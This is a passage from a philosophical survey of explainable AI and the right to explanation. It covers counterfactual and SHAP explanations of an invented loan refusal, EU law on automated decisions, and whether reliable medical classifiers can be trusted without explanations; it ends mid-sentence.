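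People can sometimes correct an algorithm's mistakes with only a general description of how it works. The Australian government looked for welfare overpayments with an algorithm that spread each person's yearly income evenly over the year. As a result, it sent mistaken debt notices to seasonal workers, who earned most of their money in a few months. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could correct the mistakes without an explanation of their own notice.

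### Objections to the right

Taylor (2024), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, doubts that automated systems can supply what the right requires. It is not clear that anyone can reliably identify which factors affected a complex system's output. Even when someone can, knowing the factor is often not enough. Suppose a bank tells an applicant that it refused her a mortgage because she had no long-term loan history. She may want to know whether the bank uses loan history because it indicates responsible borrowing or merely because it correlates with being rich. She would then be asking for a reason, and Taylor thinks asking software for its reasons is as misguided as asking a cloud why it rained. A right to explanation would also subject banks to far more scrutiny than bank managers ever faced.

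The worry about difference-makers applies less to counterfactuals, because the bank can find them by running the model on altered applications. The point about reasons is correct about software, but Vredenburgh wants the reasons from the bank, which chose the model and decided to act on it. Taylor replies that institutions usually keep their reasons hidden too, but a right to explanation is meant to overcome that secrecy. Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, similarly argue that people who want to challenge decisions need algorithms to be justifiable rather than transparent.

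Taylor proposes judging automated decisions by their outcomes instead, for example by checking whether a bank's refusals consistently favour the rich. This could reveal a pattern that no single applicant would notice, but it would do little for Elena if the bank had simply made a mistake about her. Taylor also accepts that it is unclear how well a focus on outcomes can protect individual autonomy.

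Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that in most cases the right is superfluous, impossible to satisfy or not the best way to secure the benefits people want from it. They also see no justification for demanding more of automated decisions than of similar areas of policy. They concede that sometimes only an explanation would catch an unjustified decision, but think such cases are too rare and scattered to support a right. Vredenburgh could reply that people can't tell in advance whether theirs is one of the rare cases. The disagreement is then partly empirical, because it depends on how many bad decisions audits, appeals and data checks would miss.

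An explanation helps people advocate for themselves only if it is true and they can check it. Cordasco and Véliz argue in the *Journal of Business Ethics* that these two requirements conflict with making accurate decisions when decision-makers have to discover the right criteria as they go, instead of fixing them in advance. The interest in self-advocacy therefore can't by itself support a general right to an explanation, though legality, fairness or trust may still require a full one in particular cases. The objection seems stronger for a company choosing a new director than for a bank that lends by a fixed formula.

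### Which errors counterfactuals expose

Counterfactuals appear to avoid much of this dispute because they are easy to produce and understand. Huang and Grote test them against several ways a decision can go wrong, with mostly discouraging results.

The case for giving explanations to affected people is strongest when the explanations reveal discrimination. If Elena learns that she would have received the loan had she been a man, with everything else the same, she has strong grounds for a complaint. This is true even if the bank approves men and women at equal rates overall, because her complaint is about her own application. But somebody has to test the right counterfactual. Suppose a different formula also gave her 44 points, after deducting five because she is a woman and five because she is a foreign citizen. Removing one deduction would raise her score to 49, which is still too low,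 while removing both would raise it to 54 and get her the loan. Checking each feature separately would therefore miss the discrimination. With n forbidden features there are at least 2ⁿ − 1 combinations to test, which is 3 for two features and 1,023 for ten.

A model can also be accurate in general and wrong about one person for a reason that she knows. Under the original formula, Elena would have received the loan if she had spent three years in her job instead of one. A short time in a job may well predict unstable income, but she works on construction projects under one-year contracts and has been continuously employed for the past ten years. She can learn from the counterfactual which pattern to dispute, but she still has to work out why the bank counts years of service and why that reason doesn't apply to her. Disputing the prediction in Huang and Grote's own example requires more expertise.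 A model predicts chronic fatigue for a vegan because vegan diets are often low in iron, but he has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron.

Counterfactuals are least useful for errors in the data. Suppose Elena paid off a car loan in the spring and now repays €200 a month, but the bank's record still says €500. With the correct figure, she would score 56 points and get the loan. If the bank told her that repayments of €300 would have been low enough, she would see that something was wrong. If it told her about the €34,000 income instead, she might spend a year earning more to make up for a clerical mistake. Both statements are true of the model, but nothing ensures that she gets the useful one. Huang and Grote point out that the bank could catch every such error by showing applicants their records and asking them to check for mistakes. This supports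 Karlan and Kugelberg, since an explanation is superfluous in this case.

Huang and Grote propose letting people submit their own counterfactuals. Elena could enter her application again with a different sex, a longer period of service or her real repayments, and see whether the result changed. She knows facts about herself that the bank doesn't, and she would no longer depend on the bank's choice of explanation.

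The number of attempts would have to be limited, because people can use the answers to reconstruct a model or infer private information from it. With a formula this simple, a rival could work out the relative weights by changing one figure at a time and noting where refusals turn into approvals. Elena might also waste her attempts because she doesn't know which details about herself matter. Huang and Grote would give applicants a caseworker to help with this, much as patients with an unexplained headache often need a doctor's questions to work out which of their habits matter. Caseworkers make the scheme expensive. It also works only if the system Elena queries is the one that refused her, which she can't check from home.

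### When the decision-maker chooses the explanation

The income counterfactual suits the bank better than the one about repayments because it places the burden on Elena and conceals the bank's mistake. Huang and Grote use Sullivan and Kasirzadeh's term "explanation hacking" for choosing, among true explanations, those that serve the decision-maker. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh would require the explanation that best helps the person understand why the decision was made. Huang and Grote reply that this isn't enough to let people contest a decision. An applicant has grounds to object if a different ethnicity would have reversed a refusal, even if ethnicity was not the main reason for it.

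*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022), by Sebastian Bordt, Ulrike von Luxburg and colleagues, argues that explanation methods applied to a finished model, including LIME, SHAP and counterfactuals, can't provide the transparency that legislators want from them. In realistic cases these methods can produce many different explanations of the same output, and there is no agreed standard for identifying the correct one. A provider whose interests conflict with the recipient's can therefore choose the explanation that suits it without saying anything false.

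SHAP illustrates the problem because its starting value depends on which people the bank compares Elena with. For a formula that simply adds up weighted features, SHAP calculates each feature's contribution by multiplying its weight by the difference between Elena's value and the group's average. The table shows the results for two invented groups.

| Comparison group | Average income | Average years in job | Average monthly repayments | Income's contribution | Job's contribution | Repayments' contribution |
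|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | €32,000 | 6 | €400 | −4 | −20 | −4 |
| Approved applicants | €45,000 | 7 | €300 | −30 | −24 | −8 |

Compared with all applicants, Elena did badly mainly because of her short time in the job, but compared with approved applicants, the main problem was her income. Both calculations are correct. If the bank's female applicants tended to have less time in their jobs because they had taken time off to raise children, the bank would have an obvious motive to use the second comparison.

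A rule that fixed the comparison group in advance would remove this choice, but the bank would still choose the method and its settings. An independent examiner with access to the model could test it directly instead of relying on the bank's explanation.

### European law in December 2026

If Elena lives in the European Union, she has some rights under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data. Article 22 restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. If such a decision is allowed on the basis of a contract or her consent, she can still express her point of view, contest the decision and demand that a human intervene. Article 15 entitles her to a copy of her data and to "meaningful information about the logic involved". No article is titled "right to explanation", and lawyers long disputed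 whether the GDPR contained such a right. Selbst and Powles (2017) argued in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* that the right exists and derives from Articles 13 to 15.

The EU Court of Justice confirmed the right on 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court ruled that Article 15 entitles people to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result from their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. Telling people how far different data would have changed the result may be enough. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the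 competing interests.

Elena's bank could perhaps satisfy this ruling with the income counterfactual, although the Court also said that the explanation should help people contest decisions. A copy of her data, which she has a right to, would help her more because it would show the outdated €500, and Article 16 would entitle her to have it corrected.

Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, adds a further right. It covers decisions based on the output of most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, which include systems that assess people's creditworthiness. According to the text reproduced in RGPD's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, a person can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision if the decision significantly affects her and she considers that it harms her health,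 safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 does not require the decision to be fully automated, so it could help Elena if a loan officer had approved the refusal. However, it applies only where EU law does not already provide the right, and AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, expects it to remain secondary to the GDPR.

It is uncertain whether Elena can already use Article 86. The Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026. A few days earlier, an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI took effect (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2026). The National Law Review reports that it postponed the obligations for Annex III systems, including those for credit assessment, to 2 December 2027. The amended list of exceptions to the general date, reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional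 provisions*, does not include Article 86, so on a literal reading the article has applied since August 2026.

But the postponed provisions include the rules that classify systems as high-risk. The bank could argue that its model will not be a high-risk system until December 2027, and that Article 86 does not apply to it before then. Elena could answer that Article 86 refers to the systems listed in Annex III, and that this list already exists. The dates alone do not resolve this question, so for now the GDPR is the safer basis for her request.

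### Explanations of a worthless prediction

None of these purposes requires the explanation to show that the model was right. Suppose the bank's model deducted points from people who typed their applications in capital letters, and predicted defaults no better than chance. An accurate explanation of why the bank refused Elena would be excellent for recourse, because she could retype the form. It would also give her strong grounds to contest the decision, but it would give nobody a reason to believe that she would have defaulted.

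A person can have grounds to contest a decision even if the prediction behind it is correct. If the bank refused Elena because of her ethnicity, she has a legitimate complaint even if she would have failed to repay. In her complaint about the one-year contracts, however, she argues that the prediction is probably wrong. An explanation can help her make that argument by revealing that the output has a weak basis, but an explanation without visible weaknesses doesn't necessarily show that the output is correct.

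People may also want reasons from institutions that are usually right. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues that even accurate decisions seem arbitrary to people who can't tell why a system acted, which makes them less likely to accept its authority. When it isn't feasible to explain individual decisions, Abiri suggests published principles, short letters giving reasons, and a second look at contested cases. *Accuracy is not all you need!* (2026) concludes that institutions must be able to explain their decisions, and that they can do this while using opaque systems if they don't largely hand the decisions over to those systems. Elena's bank could publish its lending policy, show her the record, give its reasons and have an employee reconsider her application, all without any evidence that she would have defaulted.

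## What an explanation should contain: causes, reasons or facts about the world

Unlike Elena, the dermatologist has to decide whether an output is correct, and an explanation can help her only if it contains the right kind of information. Writers on the subject have proposed three kinds: what caused the output, what reasons support it, and what is true of the thing it describes. For a mole that the classifier labels "malignant", an explanation of each kind might read:

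- **Cause:** the patch of the photograph at the mole's lower left edge raised the "malignant" score.
- **Reason:** the mole has an irregular border, which counts in favour of a diagnosis of melanoma.
- **Fact about the disease:** the border is irregular because cancerous cells are spreading faster in some directions than in others.

Some of these statements can be true when others are false, though they are easy to confuse. If the classifier had responded to pen ink along the edge of a smooth, harmless mole, only the statement about the cause would be true. If the mole were harmless but irregular, the doctor would have a reason for the diagnosis, but the diagnosis would be wrong.

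### Causes chosen for a listener

Most explanation methods report causes of the output. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2018) complains that researchers mostly rely on their own intuitions about what makes an explanation good. He argues that they should study how people explain things to each other, and surveys more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science.

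One of Miller's main findings is that explanations are contrastive. People ask why one thing happened instead of another, which Miller calls the foil, and the answer depends on the foil. If the doctor asks why the classifier labelled this mole "malignant" instead of "benign", the answer might be its uneven pigment. If she asks why it labelled this mole "malignant" but not the one on the patient's shoulder, which also has uneven pigment, the answer has to be something else, such as a difference in their borders.

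Explanations are also selective. An event may have countless causes, but people pick out one or two, partly because of cognitive biases. Explanations are social too, because the person explaining adapts them to what the listener already seems to believe. Finally, Miller finds that people prefer causes to probabilities. A statistical generalization doesn't satisfy them as an explanation unless they also learn what causes the pattern.

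Mittelstadt and colleagues likewise want explanations to be contrastive, selective and interactive, and they criticize AI researchers for mostly producing something else. They describe a simplified model such as LIME's as a do-it-yourself kit for explanations. An expert can use it to answer her own "what if" questions, but a layperson still has to build the explanation. They borrow an example from Miller to show why a list of weights can be a poor answer. Someone who believes that a creature is a bee because it has six legs and four wings won't change their mind on hearing that it has only three wings, since a bee can lose one. Hearing that it has two might persuade them that it is a fly, but they would need to hear that it has eight legs and no wings to believe that it is a spider. No single weight for "number of wings" captures these distinctions, but it is easy to say why the creature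 is a bee and not a fly.

Some selection is unavoidable. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026) proves that when an AI system performs well in a complex environment, no short explanation of its behaviour can be completely faithful. It concludes that explanations should cover only the behaviour that matters for the application. Someone has to decide which behaviour matters, and the criteria from social science are not enough for that decision if the aim is to show that the output is right.

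Suppose that the classifier would have labelled the mole "benign" if there had been no surgical ink on the skin. An explanation that mentions the ink is contrastive, selects one cause, and allows the doctor to ask follow-up questions. It meets all the criteria but gives her no reason to think the mole is malignant. An explanation that mentioned an irregular border would meet them equally well. The criteria can't distinguish the two because they concern how well an explanation answers the listener's question, and her question was about the classifier. Mittelstadt and colleagues themselves caution that an explanation of a single decision is not evidence that the model as a whole is trustworthy.

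People's preference for causes over probabilities widens the gap between what satisfies them and what helps them decide whether to believe an output. In the 2019 test described earlier, 22 of the classifier's 39 "malignant" outputs on unmarked skin were correct. That figure is among the most useful facts for a doctor deciding whether to believe the label, but it doesn't explain why the classifier chose that label. Miller accepts that truth and likelihood matter, but he studies what satisfies people who ask why, and a designer who aimed only to satisfy them could leave the figure out.

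### Reasons as beliefs and goals

People usually explain each other's decisions by giving reasons rather than describing events in the brain. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) points out that such explanations are already contrastive, because they present what someone did as a choice among alternatives. *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* (Zerilli, 2022) argues that explanations in terms of beliefs and goals are often enough to assess whether an automated decision is justified, even if they are incomplete and don't follow the system's computation.

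Zerilli relies on what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance: predicting how something will behave by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. It is far easier to predict a chess computer's next move by assuming that it wants to win and knows the rules and the position than by studying its code or the flow of electrons in its circuits. The same assumption helps to explain a move afterwards. If people who know chess learn that the computer moved its knight because that move offered the best balance of risks and gains, they can judge whether it was a good move. Zerilli thinks it is enough that something plays the same role in predicting the machine as a belief does in predicting a person. He does not claim that machines literally have beliefs.

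He first argues that when a machine takes over a decision from a person, the same standards should apply unless there is a special reason for different ones. Judges and officials explain their decisions by citing beliefs and goals, and people accept these explanations even though human brains are also too complex to follow.

Zerilli also defends such explanations for their brevity and predictive accuracy. If a council bans tall buildings, its residents will learn more from hearing that it wanted to protect nearby recreational facilities than from scans of the councillors' brains. If people can use the stated reasons to predict other decisions, that is evidence that the decision was really based on them. For example, suppose a network's only rule is to rate prisoners as high-risk if they are over 21 and their offence scores above 8 out of 10 for seriousness. Anyone who knows the rule can predict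 that an 18-year-old with an offence scored at 7 will get a low rating. Real systems can be almost this easy to predict. Zerilli cites a 2018 finding that a person's age and number of previous convictions were enough to predict the ratings of an American tool that used 137 variables.

Zerilli thinks that existing methods already produce explanations of this form. When a method explains the label "malignant" by showing similar tumours from the training data, he takes this to mean that the network believes this tumour looks like others that it believes are malignant. His clearest example is an image classifier that Ribeiro and colleagues examined with LIME. The classifier was supposed to tell wolves from huskies but relied on snow in the background, because most of the wolves in its training photographs stood in snow. Expressed as a reason, this would be "snow in an image indicates a wolf",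 which anyone who knows that wolves aren't always in snow can dismiss.

The user has to supply that knowledge. Zerilli says that these explanations only purport to justify a decision, and that someone who knows the subject must judge whether the reasons are good. In one case he discusses, a system found that pneumonia patients with asthma were more likely to recover. The likely cause was that hospitals treated them more aggressively, but a user who didn't know this could easily have drawn the wrong lesson. Zerilli accepts that some correlations have no known explanation, and that even a detailed account of the system may not reveal whether a decision based on them is justified. A classifier is most useful to a doctor when it detects something she would have missed, but if the mole classifier relied on a faint texture that dermatologists had never studied, she couldn't tell whether this was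 a good reason.

Predictive accuracy is also weaker evidence than Zerilli suggests. He considers a model that uses criminal history and age, both of which correlate with race. An explanation that cited race might predict the model's scores well even though the model did not use race as an input. He calls such an explanation somewhat misleading but still valuable. But a court would assess a score based on race very differently from one based on previous convictions. The same problem could make a bad classifier look good. If the moles that surgeons marked in ink mostly had irregular borders, an explanation that cited the border would accurately predict the labels of a classifier that was responding to the ink.

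### Reasons for resolving a disagreement

Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, defend a related view by considering who is responsible for a decision. In their example, a personnel manager named Herbert wants to shortlist an applicant, April, but his company's AI system recommends excluding her. His reasons are good but not conclusive, and he can't weigh them against the system's reasons because he can't find out what those are. Whether or not he follows the recommendation, his choice is arbitrary. Baum and colleagues conclude that he isn't directly responsible for it, because he can't tell whether he is wronging April or harming his company. When he and the system agree, its recommendation makes no difference to his decision, so he needs an explanation in exactly the cases where the system could improve that decision.

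Baum and colleagues distinguish two senses of "reason". A normative reason is a fact that actually favours an action. A motivating reason is whatever a person treats as favouring it, rightly or wrongly. Someone who eats spinach because they falsely believe it is a good source of iron has a motivating reason but, as far as iron is concerned, no normative one. For an AI system, Baum and colleagues count information as a motivating reason if it plays the right role in determining the output, whether or not the system is aware of anything. They want explanations to report the most relevant motivating reasons and their weights, so that the user can judge whether those reasons are also normative.

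With such an explanation, a dermatologist could find out where her assessment differed from the classifier's. The two might differ on a fact, for instance if the classifier had treated a shadow as dark pigment. Or they might match on the facts but differ on what follows from them. For example, the classifier might count irregular pigment towards "malignant". The doctor sees the irregular pigment too, but she also knows that a surgeon removed part of this mole last year and that harmless moles can look irregular when they grow back, so she doesn't count it towards "malignant".

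Baum and colleagues call a consideration of this kind a disabler. In their example, April got into Yale after her mother bribed the university. The system treats the bribe both as a disabler, which stops her time at Yale from counting in her favour, and as a reason against hiring her. Herbert would learn from a counterfactual explanation only that the system would have recommended April if there had been no bribe. He couldn't tell which role the bribe had played, and he might agree with the system about one but not the other.

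This is a better argument for giving reasons than Zerilli's appeal to parity, because it shows what a user could do with them. The doctor could combine the classifier's reading of the photograph with facts that the classifier never received. But researchers would need a method that correctly recovers the reasons' roles and weights, and Baum and colleagues leave most of that work for later. They suggest starting from approximations like LIME's, whose faithfulness is in doubt.

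Following a system without knowing its reasons is not always arbitrary. If the classifier had usually been right when it disagreed with the doctor, she would have a good reason to follow it. Baum and colleagues concede this, but reply that the person and the system may have equally good records, or that nobody may know their records. Not knowing the records is a serious problem in hiring, since companies rarely learn how rejected applicants would have done. It is less serious in dermatology, where biopsies settle many of the disagreements.

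### Whether a classifier has reasons

Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, argues that Zerilli and Baum and colleagues have misclassified what explanation methods provide. His argument considers the two main families of views about what it is to explain a decision by someone's reasons:

1. On causal or dispositional views, a reason explanation cites states of the decision-maker that underlie the decision. These states must ground normative attitudes, such as regarding an irregular border as a point in favour of a diagnosis.
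2. It is unclear how the internal states of an opaque model could ground such attitudes.
3. On interpretative views, a reason explanation shows the decision in a positive light from the decision-maker's perspective. Whoever gives the explanation must be able to answer further questions accurately about why the decision-maker regards something as a reason.
4. This also presupposes a decision-maker with recognizable concerns and beliefs.
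5. Opaque models and the methods for explaining them do not meet these conditions.
6. Therefore, neither family of views supports the claim that the methods provide reason explanations.

A human dermatologist easily meets the conditions. If someone asks why she cares about the border, she can answer that irregular growth is a sign of cancer, and that she wants to find cancer before it spreads. Her answers fit together because they reflect a concern for the patient that anyone can recognize. A heat map can highlight the same border, but it doesn't explain why the border matters or what purpose examining it serves.

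Baum and colleagues would probably reject the requirement of normative attitudes, since on their definition a reason only has to play a certain role in producing the output. In *The Reasons of AI Systems*, Schmidt, Baum and colleagues defend this approach further, starting from the premise that people use AI systems because they work so well. Zerilli would say that if people can predict what a classifier does by attributing concerns and beliefs to it, then it has all the concerns and beliefs it needs. Graff is describing reasons in the ordinary human sense, so the disagreement is partly about how broadly to use the word "reason".

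The claim that models lack recognizable concerns and beliefs may also be truer of some systems than of others. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers observes that even thermostats have goals and representations in some sense, and proposes explaining AI systems by the propositions that describe their goals and their models of the world. *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons* (2025) presents a first step towards this, based on a formal theory of reasons. If researchers found such states in language models, Graff's premise would be harder to defend for those systems. It would remain plausible for a mole classifier, which turns pixels into a score and has nothing resembling a concern for the patient.

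Graff also warns that people who interpret explanations as reasons may form false expectations and rely on the system too much. This seems right. When a colleague tells the doctor she based a diagnosis on the border, the doctor can assume she didn't also count the pen ink as a sign of cancer, because the colleague knows what cancer is. The doctor can't assume this about a classifier, even if its heat map is brightest over the border.

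*Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* identifies another difference between people and machines that also weakens the parity argument. People who give a reason for a decision then tend to regulate their behaviour to fit it. A doctor who says she ordered a biopsy because of an irregular border has some motive to order one for the next mole with a similar border. A heat map for one photograph does not make the classifier treat the next photograph the same way.

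Graff recommends treating the methods' outputs as other kinds of explanation, such as causal ones. Zerilli could accept this without giving up much, because he allows that an explanation that doesn't mention beliefs and goals is just as good if it is brief and supports accurate predictions. "Snow raised the score for 'wolf'" reveals the classifier's fault just as well as "it believed that snow indicates a wolf" does, and it doesn't suggest that the classifier has any concept of a wolf.

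### Justifying a decision without explaining it

If explanation methods can't supply motivating reasons, it may be better to look for normative reasons elsewhere. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) argue for this in *Justifiability and AI*, claiming that an algorithm can be justifiable even if nobody can explain it. Babic was among the critics who had earlier called the products of explanation methods rationalizations.

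One of their examples is John, who gives blood because he thinks he may have an infectious disease and knows that the blood service will test for it. This motivating reason fully explains what he does but doesn't justify it, because he could get the same test from his doctor without putting anyone at risk. Conversely, a decision can be justifiable whatever motivated it. An American appeal judge reviewing a trial judge's ruling asks whether the stated reasons are legally sound. She doesn't normally try to discover whether something else, such as sympathy for the police, really motivated the trial judge.

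Babic and colleagues apply this to Tom, a patient whom an algorithm has placed low in the queue for a kidney. A LIME explanation would list the features with the largest weights in a simplified model. They think Tom needs a moral justification instead, based on factors such as how urgently each patient needs a kidney, how likely each transplant is to succeed, and whether race played any part. Understanding the algorithm wouldn't be enough to make it acceptable. They imagine a completely transparent one that weighs all the proper factors but also lowers the priority of patients who drive red sports cars. People would trust it less once they understood it. Babic and colleagues conclude that people can trust a model that is reliable and justifiable even if they can't readily understand it.

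Babic and colleagues mean an ethical justification for the way a system distributes expected benefits and harms. A clinic could give this kind of justification for using a mole classifier by weighing the melanomas it catches against the needless biopsies it causes, and by checking that it works for patients of every skin colour. But that wouldn't show that a particular patient's mole was malignant. Babic and colleagues recognise this and treat reliability as a separate requirement, but it limits their comparison with the courts. Appeal judges generally accept the facts as the trial court found them and ask whether the decision was sound given those facts. A dermatologist can't do the same, because she still has to establish whether the mole is malignant.

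The distinction between the two senses of "reason" is still useful for beliefs. A normative reason to believe that the mole is malignant is something that indicates cancer, whether or not it influenced the classifier. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026) argues that science depends on such reasons. Scientists give reasons for a claim so that other researchers can evaluate it, identify disagreements and propose alternatives. They don't have to report how they came to think of the claim. An explanation of the mole's label could also contain normative reasons, and the doctor might be able to check them against the patient. But they would have to be correct about the disease, and it isn't obvious that anyone could extract them from the classifier.

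### From the model to the disease

One suggestion is to combine two things that researchers already try to measure. If the model accurately predicts the disease, and the explanation accurately describes the model, it is tempting to infer that the explanation describes the disease. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that this inference fails even if the model and the explanation are both perfect. They write about scientists who explain models in order to learn about nature, but a doctor makes the same inference if she treats a heat map as information about melanoma. They represent it as a chain:

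f ← h* ← g*

Here f is the true relation between inputs and outcomes, h* is the trained model that approximates it, and g* is the explanation that approximates the model. In the lesion case, f relates a mole's appearance to whether it is cancerous, h* is the classifier and g* is the heat map. Researchers test reliability by comparing the classifier's outputs with biopsy results, and faithfulness by comparing the heat map with the classifier. Neither test uses the structure of the disease, by which Oh and Jin mean the causes and mechanisms that produce the outcomes. They conclude that no combination of the two tests can establish whether the model works the way the disease does. More detailed methods don't help, because even a complete circuit diagram of the network describes only the network.

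Oh and Jin support this with three cases. The first is a real one, from a 2021 study by DeGrave, Janizek and Lee of networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Saliency maps correctly showed that the networks relied partly on the edges of the images and on the markers that distinguish left from right. When the researchers swapped these markers between positive and negative images, the output changed far more than when they swapped random patches. The positive and negative images came from different sources, so details of the source had become clues to the diagnosis. In new hospitals, where those clues were useless, the networks lost about half their performance. The maps highlighted the markers just as they highlighted cloudy areas of lung, so the researchers had to know something about X-rays and the source of these images to recognize that the markers were irrelevant.

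In the second case, testing in new hospitals doesn't reveal the problem. If sick patients lie in a different position from healthy ones everywhere researchers can test, a model that detects the disease and a model that detects the position will make identical predictions and be equally accurate in every test. A faithful explanation would show which feature each model used, but not which feature belonged to the disease. The models' predictions would differ for a sick patient lying in the healthy position. To get such a case, researchers would have to edit an image or find a ward that puts all its patients in the same position. Either way, they would need to know something already about the disease and how it relates to posture.

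The third case has no misleading features. Two models give the right answer for every possible input, but only one does so through a structure that matches the phenomenon's own. Each model has a perfectly faithful explanation. If two scientists each take a different model's explanation as a description of nature, only the one with the matching model will be right. Oh and Jin argue that this scientist is merely lucky and doesn't have knowledge, because both scientists have equally good evidence.

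Oh and Jin support this with the principle that credentials can't justify a true belief if someone with a false belief could have them too. As it stands, the principle is too strong. A doctor who relies on a good validation study has the same evidence when the classifier is right as on the rare occasions when it is wrong, and her belief can still be justified when it is right. But the argument doesn't depend on the principle. Oh and Jin also cite the philosopher Emily Sullivan for the claim that machine learning models ordinarily track things through structures that differ from those of the things themselves. If that is true, a scientist needs a special reason to think that her model is an exception, and neither the model's reliability nor the faithfulness of the explanation provides one.

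Oh and Jin accept that an explanation may describe the world if researchers have built causal knowledge into the model, so that it has to share the structure of the disease. But the researchers would have supplied that part of the description themselves when they designed the model. It would also cover only the parts they had specified, and the model could still carry out each step in its own way.

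How much this matters depends on what people want to conclude from an explanation. Oh and Jin's argument rules out what they call the strong reading, on which a reliable model and a faithful explanation together show how the phenomenon actually works. They think the weak reading is defensible, on which the model and explanation show only how the phenomenon might work and so supply a hypothesis worth investigating. But they think even a hypothesis needs some outside support, such as existing theory, evidence from similar systems that scientists already understand, or the possibility of a direct test.

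For example, DeGrave and colleagues found that pink skin around the lesion influenced one or more of the dermatology classifiers they audited. If such a classifier were highly accurate, the strong reading would imply that redness had something to do with how melanoma develops. On the weak reading, a pathologist might examine tissue samples to find out whether the immune system inflames the skin around some melanomas. The redness could equally come from patients scratching moles that worry them. *The Explanation–Justification Gap in Deep Learning Astroparticle Physics* (Karaca, 2026) argues similarly that, for models that classify cosmic rays, heat maps alone can't justify scientific claims, however accurate the models are.

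Doctors usually have some of this outside support already. A dermatologist who sees a heat map over an irregular border knows from medical research that such borders are associated with melanoma. The research justifies her belief in that association, and the map shows only that the classifier responded to the same area. But she may not need to know anything about mechanisms if she only wants to decide whether to believe the label. Oh and Jin agree with reliabilists that a person can be justified in believing a reliable model's prediction without any explanation of why it is right.

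## The argument that reliability justifies belief without explanation

If a doctor can be justified in believing a reliable classifier without an explanation, she doesn't have to settle what a good explanation would contain. Several philosophers have defended this position, and their shared argument has three premises:

1. A belief is justified if a reliable process produced it.
2. Some AI systems are reliable, and tests can show which ones.
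3. People can test a system without knowing how it works.
4. Therefore, a user can be justified in believing a system's output without an explanation of it.

The researchers who tested a mole classifier in 2019, for example, needed only the photographs, the outputs and the true diagnoses.

For a reliabilist, an AI's reliability is what justifies belief in its outputs, and tests only show that it is reliable. *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* (Smart, James and colleagues, 2020) points out that a believer doesn't have to prove that the process is reliable. People can know by looking that a door is closed, even if they have no idea how vision works. Some internalists can also accept that belief is justified without an explanation. *Machine Learning and Knowledge* (Vandenburgh, 2023) notes that an accurate model's output is evidence, and that someone with no evidence against the output may reasonably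 believe it.

### Krishnan's three problems and London's comparison with medicine

Krishnan's *Against Interpretability* (2020) is one of the best-known versions of the argument. According to *Accuracy is not all you need!*, Krishnan separates three problems that people expect explanations to solve. The justification problem is how decision-makers can be justified in relying on an opaque system, and she answers it with reliabilism. The non-discrimination problem is how to find and prevent discrimination. Krishnan answers that people can compare outcomes across groups, and correct many biases, without understanding the model. The reconciliation problem is how to combine a system's output with a person's own judgment. She suggests that knowing which features the system considered is enough for this.

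Keeping these problems separate avoids mistaking an argument about one for an argument about another. For example, equal approval rates can hide discrimination against a single applicant, such as Elena. This is a good objection to Krishnan's answer about discrimination, but it has no bearing on whether a reliable prediction is believable.

Alex London (2019) compares AI with medicine in his version of the argument, which *Accuracy is not all you need!* also describes. Doctors often can't explain why their treatments work, so London sees no reason to hold AI to a higher standard. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew its mechanism, and they are still unsure why lithium stabilises mood. Plausible explanations have also misled them. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations for breast cancer because they believed that removing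 more tissue would make the cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that it didn't. London concludes that where doctors know little about the underlying causes, preferring an explainable system to a more accurate one can leave diseases undiagnosed or expose patients to unnecessary tests.

The comparison supports using opaque systems more directly than it supports believing them. If a trial shows that a drug helps one patient in four, a doctor may have good reason to prescribe it, but not to believe that it will help her next patient. A highly accurate blood test is more like a classifier, because doctors believe the test's individual results. London's conclusion matters only when people must choose between accuracy and explainability, and *Accuracy is not all you need!* cites several studies that found no clear trade-off between them.

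### The validation view

Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, gives the two sides of this dispute names and definitions:

- Validation View: if a black-box system has met the standards of safety and reliability for drugs and medical devices, a clinician is justified in using its output in decisions.
- Explanation View: a clinician is justified in using a black-box output only if she receives an explanation that enables her to understand why the system produced it.

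Holm rejects the Validation View for decisions that doctors and patients make together. In an example he takes from Bjerring and Busch, an AI system ranks treatments for a woman with breast cancer and recommends removing both breasts. Her doctor can describe the side effects and the system's accuracy, but can't tell her why the system predicts that this operation will work better than the alternatives. Holm thinks she needs that information to make an informed choice. He adds that the choice also depends on what she values, so a prediction alone can't settle it. For example, she might refuse a treatment that would end an activity she loves.

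This objection is to acting on the output, not to believing it. Holm accepts that validation can give the doctor good reason to think the system is right, and that in some cases she may defer to it on that basis alone. Studies that don't explain the system could also give the patient some of the information she needs, such as how long similar women lived after each operation.

### Computational reliabilism

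Durán and Formanek developed computational reliabilism in 2018 for computer simulations, and Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, applied it to medical AI. They imagine a system called dose-AI that calculates chemotherapy doses. Medical staff are justified in believing that a dose is right because the system is reliable, which means that its results are trustworthy most of the time. Their formal statement of the idea amounts to

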